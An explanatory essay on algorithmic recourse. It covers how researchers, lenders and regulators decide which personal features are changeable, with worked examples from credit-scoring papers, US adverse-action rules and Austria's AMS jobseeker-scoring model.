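# Who decides what a person can reasonably change when an AI judges them

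## What it means to call something about a person changeable

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use computer models to score applicants and help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a policy or a benefit. The models work from recorded facts such as age, address, education, health and income. People who get a bad result usually want to know what they can do about it, and nobody can tell them without first deciding which of those facts a person can change. That decision also affects whom people blame for a refusal and whether they think the refusal is fair.

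An imaginary loan applicant is 58, rents a flat in a poor district, left school at sixteen, has diabetes, earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The lender turns her down and has to write her a letter. Few people would object if the letter advised her to save more. More would object if it advised her to move house, go back to school or get her blood sugar under control. Advising her to be younger would be absurd, even if a younger applicant with the same record would have got the loan.

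### From a record to a refusal

A feature is any recorded fact about the applicant that the lender's model uses. The scoring model is a formula that turns her features into a single number, such as an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The threshold is the number she has to reach. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the US federal rules on credit refusals, gives lenders sample refusal letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. A lender that uses the sample letter for credit scoring tells the applicant that its system gives a numerical value to each item of information, that these values come from the repayment histories of large numbers of customers, and that she did not score enough points.

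The lender chooses the approval threshold, which affects whether an applicant can change enough to be approved. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) point out in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that a model may leave people a way to gain approval at a threshold of 50% but none at a stricter 80%, even though their records are the same in both cases.

An American lender that refuses an applicant has to give reasons, but they need not tell the applicant how to get approved. The sample reasons include "length of residence", "temporary residence" and "length of employment", and the lender need not explain how or why an item counted. It may write "length of residence" when it means that the applicant has not lived at an address long enough. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare such reasons, which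 serve mainly to justify a decision, with a newer kind of explanation meant to help people get a different decision.

A newer kind of explanation, the counterfactual explanation, states which feature values would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. The definition holds every other feature constant, and an ideal explanation changes as little as possible, but the definition doesn't require a change that the person could make. When they tried the method on a small model that predicts law students' grades, one explanation listed a higher entrance-exam score together with being white. For a model of diabetes risk, the explanations listed particular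 blood insulin levels.

Sentences like these can be true of a model and still be poor advice. Nobody can act on the one about race, though a student might need it for a complaint. The patient can't learn from the ones about insulin how to get from one level to another. Wachter and colleagues allowed for this, writing that which counterfactual is relevant depends, among other things, on how changeable the variable is.

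Recourse, the more practical idea, is a person's ability to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one by changing features they can act on. Ustun and colleagues, who argued that machine learning researchers should study recourse formally, imagine a refusal letter that lists a person's current values beside the required ones, such as five credit cards beside three, or a debt of $3,250 beside one of $1,000. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to change a past one. If a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, she can look for another internship. If she learns that being three years younger would have done so, she can't change her age, but she may have grounds to contest the decision.

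Even a counterfactual about money can mislead as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work through a case with the same salary and savings as the applicant above. Their lender adds the salary to five times the savings and approves anyone who reaches $225,000. She has

75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000

and so falls $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation might name a salary of $100,000 with the same savings, or savings of $30,000 with the same salary. Suppose, though, that people in her position put aside 30% of what they earn. A raise of $10,000 then brings another $3,000 in savings with it:

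85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

In one example, a woman needs a raise of $10,000, not the $25,000 that the explanation about salary called for, because raising her salary also changes another fact about her. Karimi and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations tell a person "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

### Three labels and four awkward features

When one feature can affect another, a feature may change even if the person cannot change it directly. Karimi and colleagues therefore use three labels. A feature is immutable if the method treats it as impossible to change, as with race or place of birth. It is mutable but not actionable if it can change but the person cannot set it directly. Their example is a credit score, which depends on things like salary and savings. Lenders that use the CFPB's sample letters likewise tell applicants that the score "can change"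 as the information in their credit report changes. A feature is actionable if the method treats it as something people can change by their own action, as with a bank balance.

Savings are easier to label than the applicant's other four features, but even that label is open to doubt. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who can raise her savings by selling some possessions from one who can save more only by earning more.

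Age could fit any of the labels. Ustun and colleagues list it as immutable, as does the recourse method in *ElliCE* (2026), which also treats foreign-worker status as fixed. Karimi and colleagues, in an example with German credit data, call age actionable but only upwards, so waiting counts as something an applicant does. By their definitions, age could equally be grouped with the credit score, because it changes but nobody can set it. A lender that treats age as immutable will never tell a 24-year-old that she would get the loan in a year. Waiting may be the easiest way for her to get it, but it might make things worse for the woman of 58.

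A person can change her address by signing another lease, but she would need a deposit, a rent she can afford and a manageable commute. Moving can also defeat its own purpose by shortening her length of residence. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with jobs, where a worker who changes employer for a higher salary shortens her length of employment, and a model that counts both features may refuse her again. An address can also be a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. Huang and Grote give the example of ZIP codes, which stand in for race in highly segregated areas. Advising her to move then means asking her to change a sign of something she cannot change.

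Education can only rise. Ustun and colleagues call a doctorate "conditionally immutable", because a person without one may still get one and a person who has one cannot give it back. The right label therefore depends on who the person is. For the applicant the way up is formally open, but a diploma could take her years of evenings, and lenders routinely retrain their models, as Barocas and colleagues note. The diploma may arrive after the rule that rewarded it has gone. (They report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat the explanation as a promise, which the lender would have to keep whatever had happened to the model.)

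In health, a single word covers conditions that treatment cures, conditions it only controls and conditions it does not affect. Treatment also requires money and a doctor. One change may also have to wait for another. Karimi and colleagues mention a patient who can have heart surgery only after medicine has controlled her blood pressure. They also observe that a dose of insulin adds to what the body is already doing and cannot switch off its own regulation, so a patient controls the dose directly but the level in her blood only indirectly. Whether the applicant can act on her diabetes may depend less on the disease than on her insurance and working hours.

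### Four questions in one word

Better labels would remove only some of this difficulty, because "changeable" combines four questions: whether the change is possible, what the person would have to spend or give up to make it, whether it is fair to ask for it, and whether the person is to blame for not having made it. People can agree about one of these and still disagree about the others.

Nobody can change their place of birth, but for other features, whether change is possible can depend on whether the question is about people in general or a particular person. Budde and colleagues call a limit "hard" when someone cannot act on a feature at all, either because nobody can or because her own situation rules it out. A lender can often work out what people in general can change without asking anyone, but to find out what a particular applicant can change, it would have to ask her. Somebody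 also has to decide which changes count as impossible. Ustun and colleagues mention a model that requires a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million, which is physically possible.

Budde and colleagues call the difficulty of a change for a particular person a "soft" limit. They describe someone who can easily raise her income, but by 10% at most, and who could raise her savings by 50% but would find it very hard. Changes can take money, time and effort, and there is no natural way to convert one into another. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that, based on its data, treats $5,000 of extra income as equivalent to one more year in a job, and a competitor whose data lead it to use $10,000 instead. The two might give the same applicant different explanations, and neither figure necessarily matches how she would weigh a raise against another year in her job. Before a recourse method can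 recommend anything, programmers have to write down the permitted changes as an action set and the assumed difficulty of each as a cost function.

Whether a person can change something, and how much money and effort it would take, are partly factual questions. More evidence about rents, wages and medical treatment would settle some disagreements, but not where "very hard" becomes "cannot", or how many evenings of study a thousand dollars is worth.

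Whether it is fair to ask someone to change something is a moral question, and facts about whether they can change it and how hard that would be cannot answer it. Marriage is an example. Ustun and colleagues list being married among the features that "should not be considered actionable". People marry and divorce all the time, so the reason cannot be that marital status is impossible to change. The natural reading is that a lender has no business asking for such a change. US law also protects some traits that people can change. The notice in the CFPB's sample letters tells applicants that creditors may not discriminate on grounds that include race and national origin, which nobody can change, but also religion and marital status, which people can, so a lender may not hold an applicant's religion against her even though she could convert.

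Advice can also be unfair because of what a person would have to give up to follow it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who is considering a new job for its better health insurance but who, according to the explanation for his failed credit application, should stay longer in his old one. Huang and Grote raise the more basic objection that recourse rests on the assumption that it is up to the person to change, which is misleading when the decision itself is morally wrong. If the lender should never have considered an applicant's diabetes, suggestions about her blood sugar only cover up the mistake.

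Blame is also a moral question, but it concerns the past, and it does not follow from the answers to the other questions. A bankruptcy, one of the sample reasons for refusal, may have been entirely a person's own fault, but she cannot now undo it. The applicant might still make up for leaving school at sixteen, and it might even be fair to suggest that she do so, but few people would blame her if she had left to support her family. Philosophers of equality argue over this line when they separate choice from circumstance, which they define as something that affects a person's life but for which others do not hold that person responsible.

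Explanations can imply who is to blame without anyone having argued for it. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender which names only the features that are easiest to change may conceal that its decision depended on something immutable, such as race, and may lead people to believe they had control over the outcome. Choosing which features to name also gives the lender new power, although the explanations were meant to give some power back to the applicant. Budde and colleagues similarly object that labels meant for everyone shift the burden of change onto individuals and can make structural limits look like personal shortcomings. They repeat Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people, who probably need recourse most often, have the least time, energy and money to pursue it.

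Programmers, public agencies, insurers, legislators, courts, the people being judged and, more recently, chatbots have had to answer these questions, often answering several at once under a single label.

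## Refused loans: how programmers label what an applicant can change

Much research on recourse starts from a formula that Ustun and colleagues published in 2019. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) credits them with the first paper to address the subject explicitly. A computer can solve the formula for one applicant in less than a tenth of a second, once a programmer has supplied the action set and the cost function.

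### The cheapest change that wins approval

The task is to

minimise cost(a; x)

subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a in A(x)

Here x is the applicant's record as a list of numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's model is f, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Ustun and colleagues study linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and a constant, and approve anyone whose total is at least zero. The action a lists the change in every feature, such as +5,000 for savings and 0 for age. The sum x + a is the record the applicant would have after those changes.

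The action set, A(x), depends on a person's current features, x. Someone with five credit cards, for example, can give up at most five. For an immutable feature, the set allows no change. The programmer can choose any cost function that meets two conditions: making no change has zero cost, and a bigger change never has a lower cost than a smaller one.

Software called an integer-programming solver then searches through combinations of discrete steps, and it can rule out whole groups of them without trying each one. It either finds the easiest permitted action that would lead to approval or proves that none exists, in which case the model gives this applicant no recourse. A method that fails to find a change without proving that none exists may have missed one.

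A toy model shows why the proof holds. Suppose a lender gives one point for each of three things an applicant can acquire, subtracts two points for one thing she cannot change, and approves at three points. An applicant with the unchangeable mark who acquires all three things scores 3 − 2 = 1, so she cannot be approved. The same check works for any linear model whose features can each move independently within set limits. If the total still falls short after every actionable feature moves as far as the action set allows in the direction that helps, no smaller combination of changes will reach the threshold.

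The certificate therefore depends on the limits the programmer chose. If income has no upper limit, a linear model that rewards income gives everybody recourse, because a large enough income outweighs anything else in the record. With a tight limit, the same model may leave many people without recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that programmers don't wrongly declare people stuck, and rely on the cost figure to expose absurd advice. Still, "no recourse" means only that the applicant can't get approved through the changes the programmer thought to permit. If the programmer marked age as immutable, for example, the proof doesn't account for the applicant getting older.

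To produce advice, the program finds the easiest action, rules out the combination of features it changes, and repeats the search with the remaining combinations. The authors call the resulting list of alternatives a flipset.

### What happened on real credit records

Ustun and colleagues measure how hard recourse is by how many percentiles an applicant must move relative to other people. If she has more savings than 40% of people and needs to have more than 60% of them to get the loan, she must move up 20 percentiles, which gives a difficulty score of 0.20. If she has to change several features, only the largest shift counts.

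They first used the records of 30,000 credit card customers to train a model to predict who would default on the next payment. They assumed that people could change their spending, payments and education, and that education could only rise. They treated age, marital status and credit history as fixed. They trained the model nine times, each time with a stronger penalty on complexity, which drove the weights of more features to zero.

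Stronger penalties hardly changed the error rate, but they left some applicants without recourse. Under the weak penalties, every applicant the model refused had some way to gain approval. Under the stronger ones, some had none, because the simpler models had dropped features those applicants could change. Among people who still had recourse, its median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A developer who picks the most accurate version could permanently shut out some applicants, even though other versions are almost as accurate and shut out nobody.

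The authors repeated the audit with different labels and traced the loss of recourse to one feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Someone who has defaulted can never change that answer. The authors propose asking instead whether the person has defaulted recently, which she can change by paying on time for long enough. Her history is the same in both cases, but the developer's wording of the question determines whether she can change the answer.

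Another experiment tested the effect of leaving a group out of the training data. Young adults in the United States often lack the credit history to qualify for loans, so lenders have few records of them to learn from. Ustun and colleagues simulated this with a data set of 150,000 people and a model that predicts financial distress within two years. They trained one version on 112,500 people and another on the same group without the 14,380 who were under 35. Each version approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first version and 0.66 under the second. Both audits used the same action set and cost function, so neither explains the gap.

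In this experiment, the full version's flipset gave one 28-year-old four routes to approval, while the other version's gave only one. Among the changes listed under the full version was an increase, from zero to one, in the number of times the applicant had been 60 to 89 days late with a payment. No sensible lender would send that advice, but the program had applied its formula correctly. The model had learned a positive weight for such delays, and the labels allowed the number to go up.

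Ustun and colleagues note that a change can flip the decision without making the borrower more likely to repay, which can leave her with a loan she will default on. They suggest keeping only actions that probably improve both the prediction and the real chance of repayment. Identifying those actions requires evidence about cause and effect that a scoring model doesn't contain.

In their last experiment, the researchers used 1,000 German loan records, left gender out of the model, and compared men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. The difficulty of getting a refusal reversed could still differ between the sexes. The advice was odd here too. One man who had asked for $15,857 over 36 months could have been approved by asking for $3,684 over 21 months and getting a telephone.

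### The same features under different labels

Researchers in this field reuse a handful of public data sets, so readers can compare how they label the same facts. In the table, the card data are the 30,000 customer records and the distress data are the 150,000 records. A dash means the work gives no label for that feature. The education entry under *ElliCE* is a general example, while the other *ElliCE* entries concern the German data.

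| Feature | Ustun and colleagues, 2019, card data | Ustun and colleagues, 2019, distress data | Ustun and colleagues, 2019, German data | Karimi and colleagues, 2020, German data | *ElliCE*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | immutable | immutable | immutable | actionable, upwards only | immutable |
| Education | actionable, upwards only | – | – | – | actionable, upwards only |
| Skilled job | – | – | immutable | – | – |
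| Marital status | immutable | – | immutable | – | – |
| Dependents | – | immutable | actionable | – | – |
| Foreign worker | – | – | immutable | – | immutable |
| Owning or renting a home | – | – | immutable | – | – |
| Years at current home | – | – | actionable | – | – |
| Late or missed payments | immutable | actionable | actionable | – | – |
| Length of the loan | – | – | actionable | mutable but not actionable | actionable |

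The sharpest disagreements are within a single paper. Ustun and colleagues treat the number of dependents as immutable in the distress data but as actionable in the German data, where it is called "NumberOfLiableIndividuals". The German model also gives a small bonus for a higher number, so the program can advise an applicant to take on another dependent. They treat a history of late payments as immutable in the card data and actionable in the other two sets. They let a person gain education in the card data but not move into a skilled job in the German data, although a skilled job is a common reason for getting an education.

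None of these data sets records an address. The closest information is about housing. Under the labels for the German data, the program cannot change a tenant into an owner, but it can change how many years she has lived in her home.

The authors give few reasons for their labels. Ustun and colleagues introduce their choices with "we assume" and say, without argument, that being married should not count as actionable. Karimi and colleagues put their labels in brackets after each feature. *ElliCE* comes closest to a principle, describing immutable features as demographic characteristics or historical records that nobody can modify. That description fits age well enough but fits foreign-worker status less well, because some foreign workers become citizens. It would also make late payments immutable, as historical records, although they were labelled actionable in 2019.

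Labels also pass from one paper to the next. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) takes its labels "unmodified" from LiCE, a shared benchmark of data, models and constraints for testing recourse methods. Reusing labels makes scientific sense, because two methods are comparable only if they obey the same rules. But a label that one team chose for convenience can then become the standard that later teams have to meet.

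These labels can greatly change the results. Sabu and colleagues tested an older method, DiCE, on the German data. Every change it suggested would have led the model to approve the loan, but only 0.4% of its suggestions respected the benchmark's immutable and one-way features. When they also required suggestions to fit a few causal rules (for instance, more years in a job imply a higher age), fewer than 1% of refused applicants got anything usable from DiCE. Their own method, which builds in the labels, found usable advice for every applicant they tested. *ElliCE* gives a smaller example. Its program first suggested that a German applicant change age, then recommended a smaller and shorter loan after the researchers marked age as immutable.

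Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object to programmers deciding what an applicant can change. They point out that some Americans may never pay down their student loans because the interest is so high, and can almost never shed them in bankruptcy, yet the 2019 paper offers debt as an obvious thing to change. Opening a savings or retirement account is not easy for an undocumented immigrant, though it looks easy. They conclude that algorithm designers should not make these decisions by building in assumptions, perhaps without noticing, about areas far outside their training. They would have panels of experts and affected people decide instead.

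The program won't run without an entry for every feature, so someone typed one in. Nobody in these papers seems to have intended a moral judgement about marriage or foreign workers.

### Putting a price on effort

The action set settles what the program may recommend, and the cost function settles which of the permitted changes it recommends first. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano explain this with an imaginary university that admits students by a formula based on their score in the SAT, an American entrance test, and their grade average at school:

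0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1

A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so she misses the cutoff by 0.1. She can make that up by raising her SAT score by 300 points, to 1500, or her grade average by 0.6, to 3.6.

To compare the two routes, the paper assumes that raising the grade average by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining 10 points on the SAT. It therefore gives each SAT point a weight of 1 and each full grade point a weight of 100. The test route takes 1 × 300 = 300 units of effort. For the grade route, the paper prints 100 × 0.6 = 600 and concludes that the student should retake the test. But 100 × 0.6 is 60, so under these weights raising her grades takes a fifth of the effort, and the paper should have recommended that instead.

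The slip does no harm to their argument, and it happens to show how much depends on the weight. The two routes cost the same when

weight × 0.6 = 300

which gives a weight of 500. Below 500 the program tells the student to work on her grades, and above 500 it tells her to retake the test. A weight of 500 means that 0.1 of a grade point is as hard to gain as 50 points on the test. Some students would find that about right and others would find it ridiculous, and the admission rule, which is the same for all of them, cannot settle it.

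Ustun and colleagues try to avoid choosing such weights by hand. Their percentile measure treats a change as harder if it would move the applicant past more people. For flipsets, they use a logarithmic variant in which progress gets harder near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who earn more, from 10% to 5%, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50% to 45%. The variant rates the first move as between six and seven times as hard as the second.

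Measuring changes in percentiles is better than comparing dollars with years, but it is still a guess about effort. By default, it treats five percentiles of education as exactly as hard as five percentiles of savings, although an expert can adjust the balance. The percentiles also come from other people's records, which don't show how a particular applicant lives. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that a cost function based on the average or most common case favours the majority over minorities and outliers. A flipset with several routes helps because the applicant can choose among them, but the program still selects which routes to include.

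Adding up the effort for each feature separately also overlooks conflicts between changes. An applicant might be able to finish a degree, cut her spending, or pay down her debts, but not all in the same year. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a person who can work overtime to clear her debts if she neglects her studies, or study if she lets her finances suffer. A program that has marked each feature as actionable will still combine them in one recommendation.

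Applicants also have to do extra work so that lenders can keep retraining their models. *ElliCE* looks for changes that would satisfy a whole family of almost equally accurate models, so that the advice still works if the lender replaces one with another. In a test with neural networks on credit data, its advice held up under every model in a deliberately altered set, while advice from a rival method, T:Rex, almost never did. But the changes it recommended were nearly twice as large as T:Rex's (5.06 against 2.77 on a standardised scale). *ElliCE* also proves that, for linear models, the required change grows as the family of models gets larger.

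Sometimes even the easiest route is too much to ask. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano imagine a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. They doubt that it is humane to tell the pilot this, because such advice suggests that people who don't follow it have only themselves to blame. The formula doesn't account for that concern unless a programmer limits the difficulty of the changes it can recommend, in which case the pilot gets a certificate of no recourse instead.

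### When one change moves another

The 2019 formula adds a change, a, to the applicant's record, x, and assumes that nothing else in the record changes. Karimi and colleagues showed that this often recommends more effort than necessary and can recommend changes that fail. For the woman with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, their method recommends a raise of $10,000, which it calculates in three steps.

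It begins by working out what is particular to her. People in her position save 30% of their salary, which would be $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than the rule predicts. Next it sets her salary to the new value of $85,000. Finally it recalculates everything that depends on salary while keeping her personal surplus:

0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000

The older method would have told her to add $5,000 to her savings without changing her salary. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this would take about twice as much effort as getting the raise. They divide each change by the feature's range across the population, so their comparison also depends on a cost function. Plenty of people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise.

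In the German example, a 32-year-old man has asked for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rates him a bad risk. The older method's advice is to wait until he is 38. The causal method's advice is to come back in a year and ask for $800 less, with the prediction that the repayment period will then fall to 22 months without further action from him. By the researchers' measure, this takes 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the older method's advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. Both methods could recommend waiting only because the researchers labelled age as something that can increase, and the German labels of 2019 would have ruled out both recommendations.

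Side effects can also work against the applicant, as when a better-paid job resets her length of employment. Barocas and colleagues compare her with a worker who stays in his job and waits for a raise. His pay and length of employment go up together, so he needs a smaller raise than the one given in an explanation that considers only income. They add that an applicant who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for six more months should probably not spend those months on gruelling work to get the raise.

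Causal reasoning also changes the labels. Karimi and colleagues argue that if a feature is immutable, the program must also leave its causes alone, because changing them could indirectly change the feature. In their example, treating race as immutable makes birthplace immutable as well. The program can still change the causes of a feature that is merely not actionable, such as a credit score, because the aim is to change that feature indirectly.

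Causal advice requires knowing what causes what. In the German example, the researchers drew the causal diagram themselves and estimated the strength of each link from the loan data. Their method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. A lender would have to defend the same assumptions about salaries, savings and loan terms for every applicant it advises. If these assumptions are wrong, the causal advice may be no safer than the advice it replaces.

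### What American lenders have to disclose

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before anyone proposed flipsets. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice with the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately entitles consumers to a list of key factors. Notices usually contain at most four reasons, although four is a strict limit only under the credit reporting law. The lender must give its actual reasons and include every principal factor.

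Neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal" clearly. The official commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, it then names the factors on which she falls furthest behind, whether or not she can change them. Congress nevertheless hoped that the notices would teach applicants, in the words of the legislative history, "where and how their credit status is deficient".

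A flipset lists changes that would get an applicant approved, which may not be the reasons she was refused. The difference matters most for features that nobody can change. The action set doesn't allow these features to change, so they never appear in a flipset, however heavily they counted. Suppose a model deducts 40 points for an applicant's age and she misses the threshold by five. The flipset lists the extra savings that would earn her five points but omits the deduction for age. Barocas and colleagues find such concealment especially worrying because the statute that requires the notices is an anti-discrimination law, and an applicant who never learns the real grounds for her refusal has no reason to contest them.

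The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but it lets statistically sound scoring systems use age as long as they do not count it against an elderly applicant. Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or older, so this protection does not cover the imaginary applicant from the previous section, who is 58. If her age were a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to name it in the notice. A flipset sent in place of the notice would list changes to her savings instead.

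The lender's power to choose what to mention extends to the interest rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender sets a rate as well as approving or refusing the loan, so any advice on how to get approved assumes some rate. The lender might let the applicant choose that rate, choose one it considers right for her, or choose the one that earns it the most. A careful borrower who wants only a cheap loan could follow the advice, qualify for an expensive one, and never learn that different steps would have led to a better rate.

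Giving the applicant more routes to approval, or an online simulator for trying out changes, would leave less to the lender's discretion. Credit bureaus and firms such as Credit Karma already offer such simulators. But enough answers eventually reveal the model, which lenders regard as a trade secret. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for flipsets and mention a German campaign to reconstruct the score of Schufa, a credit bureau, from data that volunteers sent in. Short flipsets protect the model better but can mislead the applicant. If the list does not mention length of employment, she may change jobs while following it and still be refused.

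To give an applicant the best advice, a lender would need to know whether she is ill, has a new baby or an ageing parent to look after, or is saving to go back to school, since each of these affects what she can change and how much of a burden the change would be. Explanations are supposed to give people back some control over their lives, but a lender can tailor them only by making decisions on the applicant's behalf or by collecting private details of her life. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. If lenders started to read social media for such details, people might begin to choose or hide their friends with their credit scores in mind.

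The authors concede that sharing private information can sometimes leave a person freer. People tell their lawyers a great deal, let them make important decisions, and rarely feel diminished by it. But a lawyer has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender that advises an applicant on how to change her life has no such duty.

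## Unemployed people in Austria: a score built from age, schooling, health and region

The Austrian public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, or AMS) built a score that estimated how likely an unemployed person was to find work, and planned to use it in deciding what help to offer. Researchers who study recourse hope that people can do something about a refusal, but the score was not built for that purpose. The system's official name was AMAS, short for the German for "labour market chances assistance system", but it became known as the AMS algorithm.

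The research firm Synthesis Forschung developed the model for the AMS. Its documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), describes two forecasts. The short-term forecast is the chance that a person will work at least 90 days in the next seven months, and the long-term forecast is the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. Subsidised jobs don't count towards either. A short-term chance above 66% put a person in the high group, and a long-term chance below 25% put them in the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group, where the AMS meant to concentrate its spending.

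### Nine facts and their categories

The AMS already had the data, some from jobseekers when they registered and the rest from employers through the social insurance system. Holl and colleagues sorted each of nine features into a few categories. They published only one formula, which makes the short-term forecast for newly unemployed people with a complete four-year record. The table shows how many points each category adds or subtracts in that formula.

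| Feature | Categories and points |
|---|---|
| Sex | male 0; female −0.14 |
| Age | under 30: 0; 30 to 49: −0.13; 50 or over: −0.70 |
| Citizenship | Austria 0; another EU country +0.16; elsewhere −0.05 |
| Education | compulsory schooling at most 0; apprenticeship or intermediate vocational school +0.28; higher secondary school, university or similar +0.01 |
| Health impairment | no 0; yes −0.67 |
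| Care duties (women only) | no 0; yes −0.15 |
| Previous occupation | services 0; production +0.17 |
| Regional labour market | type 1: 0; type 2: −0.34; type 3: −0.18; type 4: −0.83; type 5: −0.82 |
| Past four years: share of time in work | at least 75%: 0; less −0.74 |
| Past four years: number of years with a spell of unemployment | none 0; one +0.65; two +1.19; three or four +1.98 |
| Past four years: any spell of 180 days or more | no 0; yes −0.80 |
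| Past four years: AMS programmes attended | none 0; support −0.57; training −0.21; subsidised job −0.43 |

The last four rows make up the ninth feature, the person's earlier career. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, counted ten kinds of data because it listed the length of the current spell of unemployment separately. The developers accounted for this length by estimating new formulas at twelve points in time. They made two forecasts for each of four groups of people, sorted by how complete their records were, which gave 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 models.

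The categories were coarse. Women of 50 and 63 were in the same age group, and a health impairment was recorded only as yes or no, whatever the illness or job. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, doubt that all occupations can be sorted into production and services, since many jobs involve both. Everyone with the same combination of categories got the same forecast.

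The model left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, as well as information about employers. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law allowed the AMS to collect data on how firms recruit, but that the agency used no such data in the model. Almost every feature therefore describes the jobseeker, although the points attached to each feature depend heavily on whom employers hire.

### The score of a woman of 58

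The imaginary loan applicant from the opening section is 58, left school at sixteen and has diabetes. Suppose that she is an Austrian citizen who has just lost a service job after more than four years in it. She has no care duties. Her diabetes limits the work she can do, so the AMS records a health impairment, and she lives in a type 4 district, the type with the largest deduction. Her total, from the formula's constant of 0.10 and the deductions for sex, age, health and region, is

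0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.67 − 0.83 = −2.24

Her other features all fall in categories worth zero. A logistic function then turns the total into a chance between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^2.24) = 0.096

The model estimates that she has a slightly less than 10% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months. A total score of zero would mean a 50% chance, and the high group starts at a score of about +0.66. The next table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time and, in the last row, four at once.

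| Change to her record | Total | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.24 | 9.6% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −1.67 | 15.8% |
| Aged under 30 | −1.54 | 17.7% |
| Apprenticeship | −1.96 | 12.3% |
| Higher secondary school or university | −2.23 | 9.7% |
| No health impairment | −1.57 | 17.2% |
| Type 1 district | −1.41 | 19.6% |
| Under 30, apprenticeship, no impairment, type 1 district | +0.24 | 56.0% |

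She can't choose her age or whether she has diabetes. An apprenticeship normally takes years, and even a shortened course could use up most of the seven months in which she needs to be working. An apprenticeship would also raise her forecast by less than three percentage points, and a university degree would barely change it.

Her address is the only remaining factor she might change. The AMS assigned the regional type by home district, even if a person was looking for work elsewhere. The four changes in the last row add 2.48 points, with 1.37 from age and health, 0.83 from the district and 0.28 from education. Moving is the only way she can change any of that difference within the forecast period. If she can afford it, she can change about a third, and her predicted chance rises to roughly 20%. The points don't prove that moving would get her a job, because they come from comparing people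 who already live in different places.

Even in the last row, her forecast is 56%, ten percentage points short of the high group. Oddly, one short spell of unemployment in the past four years would put her in that group, adding 0.65 points to her score and raising the forecast to 71%. Holl and colleagues don't explain why, but seasonal workers who register every winter and return to work every spring would produce this pattern.

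Allhutter and colleagues say that jobseekers have limited influence over whether they attend AMS programmes, if the agency supports them. In the published formula, however, attending any kind of programme lowers the score. The most likely reason is that the AMS sent people on programmes when they were already struggling, so the lower score is poor evidence that courses do harm. But it means a jobseeker could not count on improving her score by attending one.

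This formula determines only whether she belongs in the high group. Whether she belongs in the low group depends on the long-term formula, which the agency did not publish. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the other models, the AMS (2019) replied that documenting them in the same way would cost about €4,500. Holl and colleagues do report that, among people with complete records, 4% fell below the 25% line at the start of unemployment, 45% after a year and 65% after two years. Among people in Vienna with patchy work records, 29% were below it on the first day.

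### Age and the rationing of help

The AMS set out its plans for the groups in a letter to the Ombud for Equal Treatment, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019). People with high chances would get little supervision and no long courses, because these tend to prolong unemployment for people who would soon find work anyway. People in the middle would get more intensive advice at AMS offices. People with low chances could choose between those offices and outside providers, whose support would be at least twice as intensive. Some wage subsidies would rise as a person's chances fell. But the most expensive programmes, such as intensive training for a skilled trade, would require a favourable assessment of likely success.

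The low group would therefore get more counselling but less of the costly training, so the common summary that it would get less help is only partly right. According to an AMS text for clients, handing this group to outside providers would also free the agency's time for the middle group. PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the later court case, reported that people in the low group could use 90 to 95% of all support measures but not expensive specialised training. That exclusion would be serious for the woman of 58, because a trade qualification is the part of her record that the AMS could most directly help her improve, and a low forecast would make it harder for her to get one.

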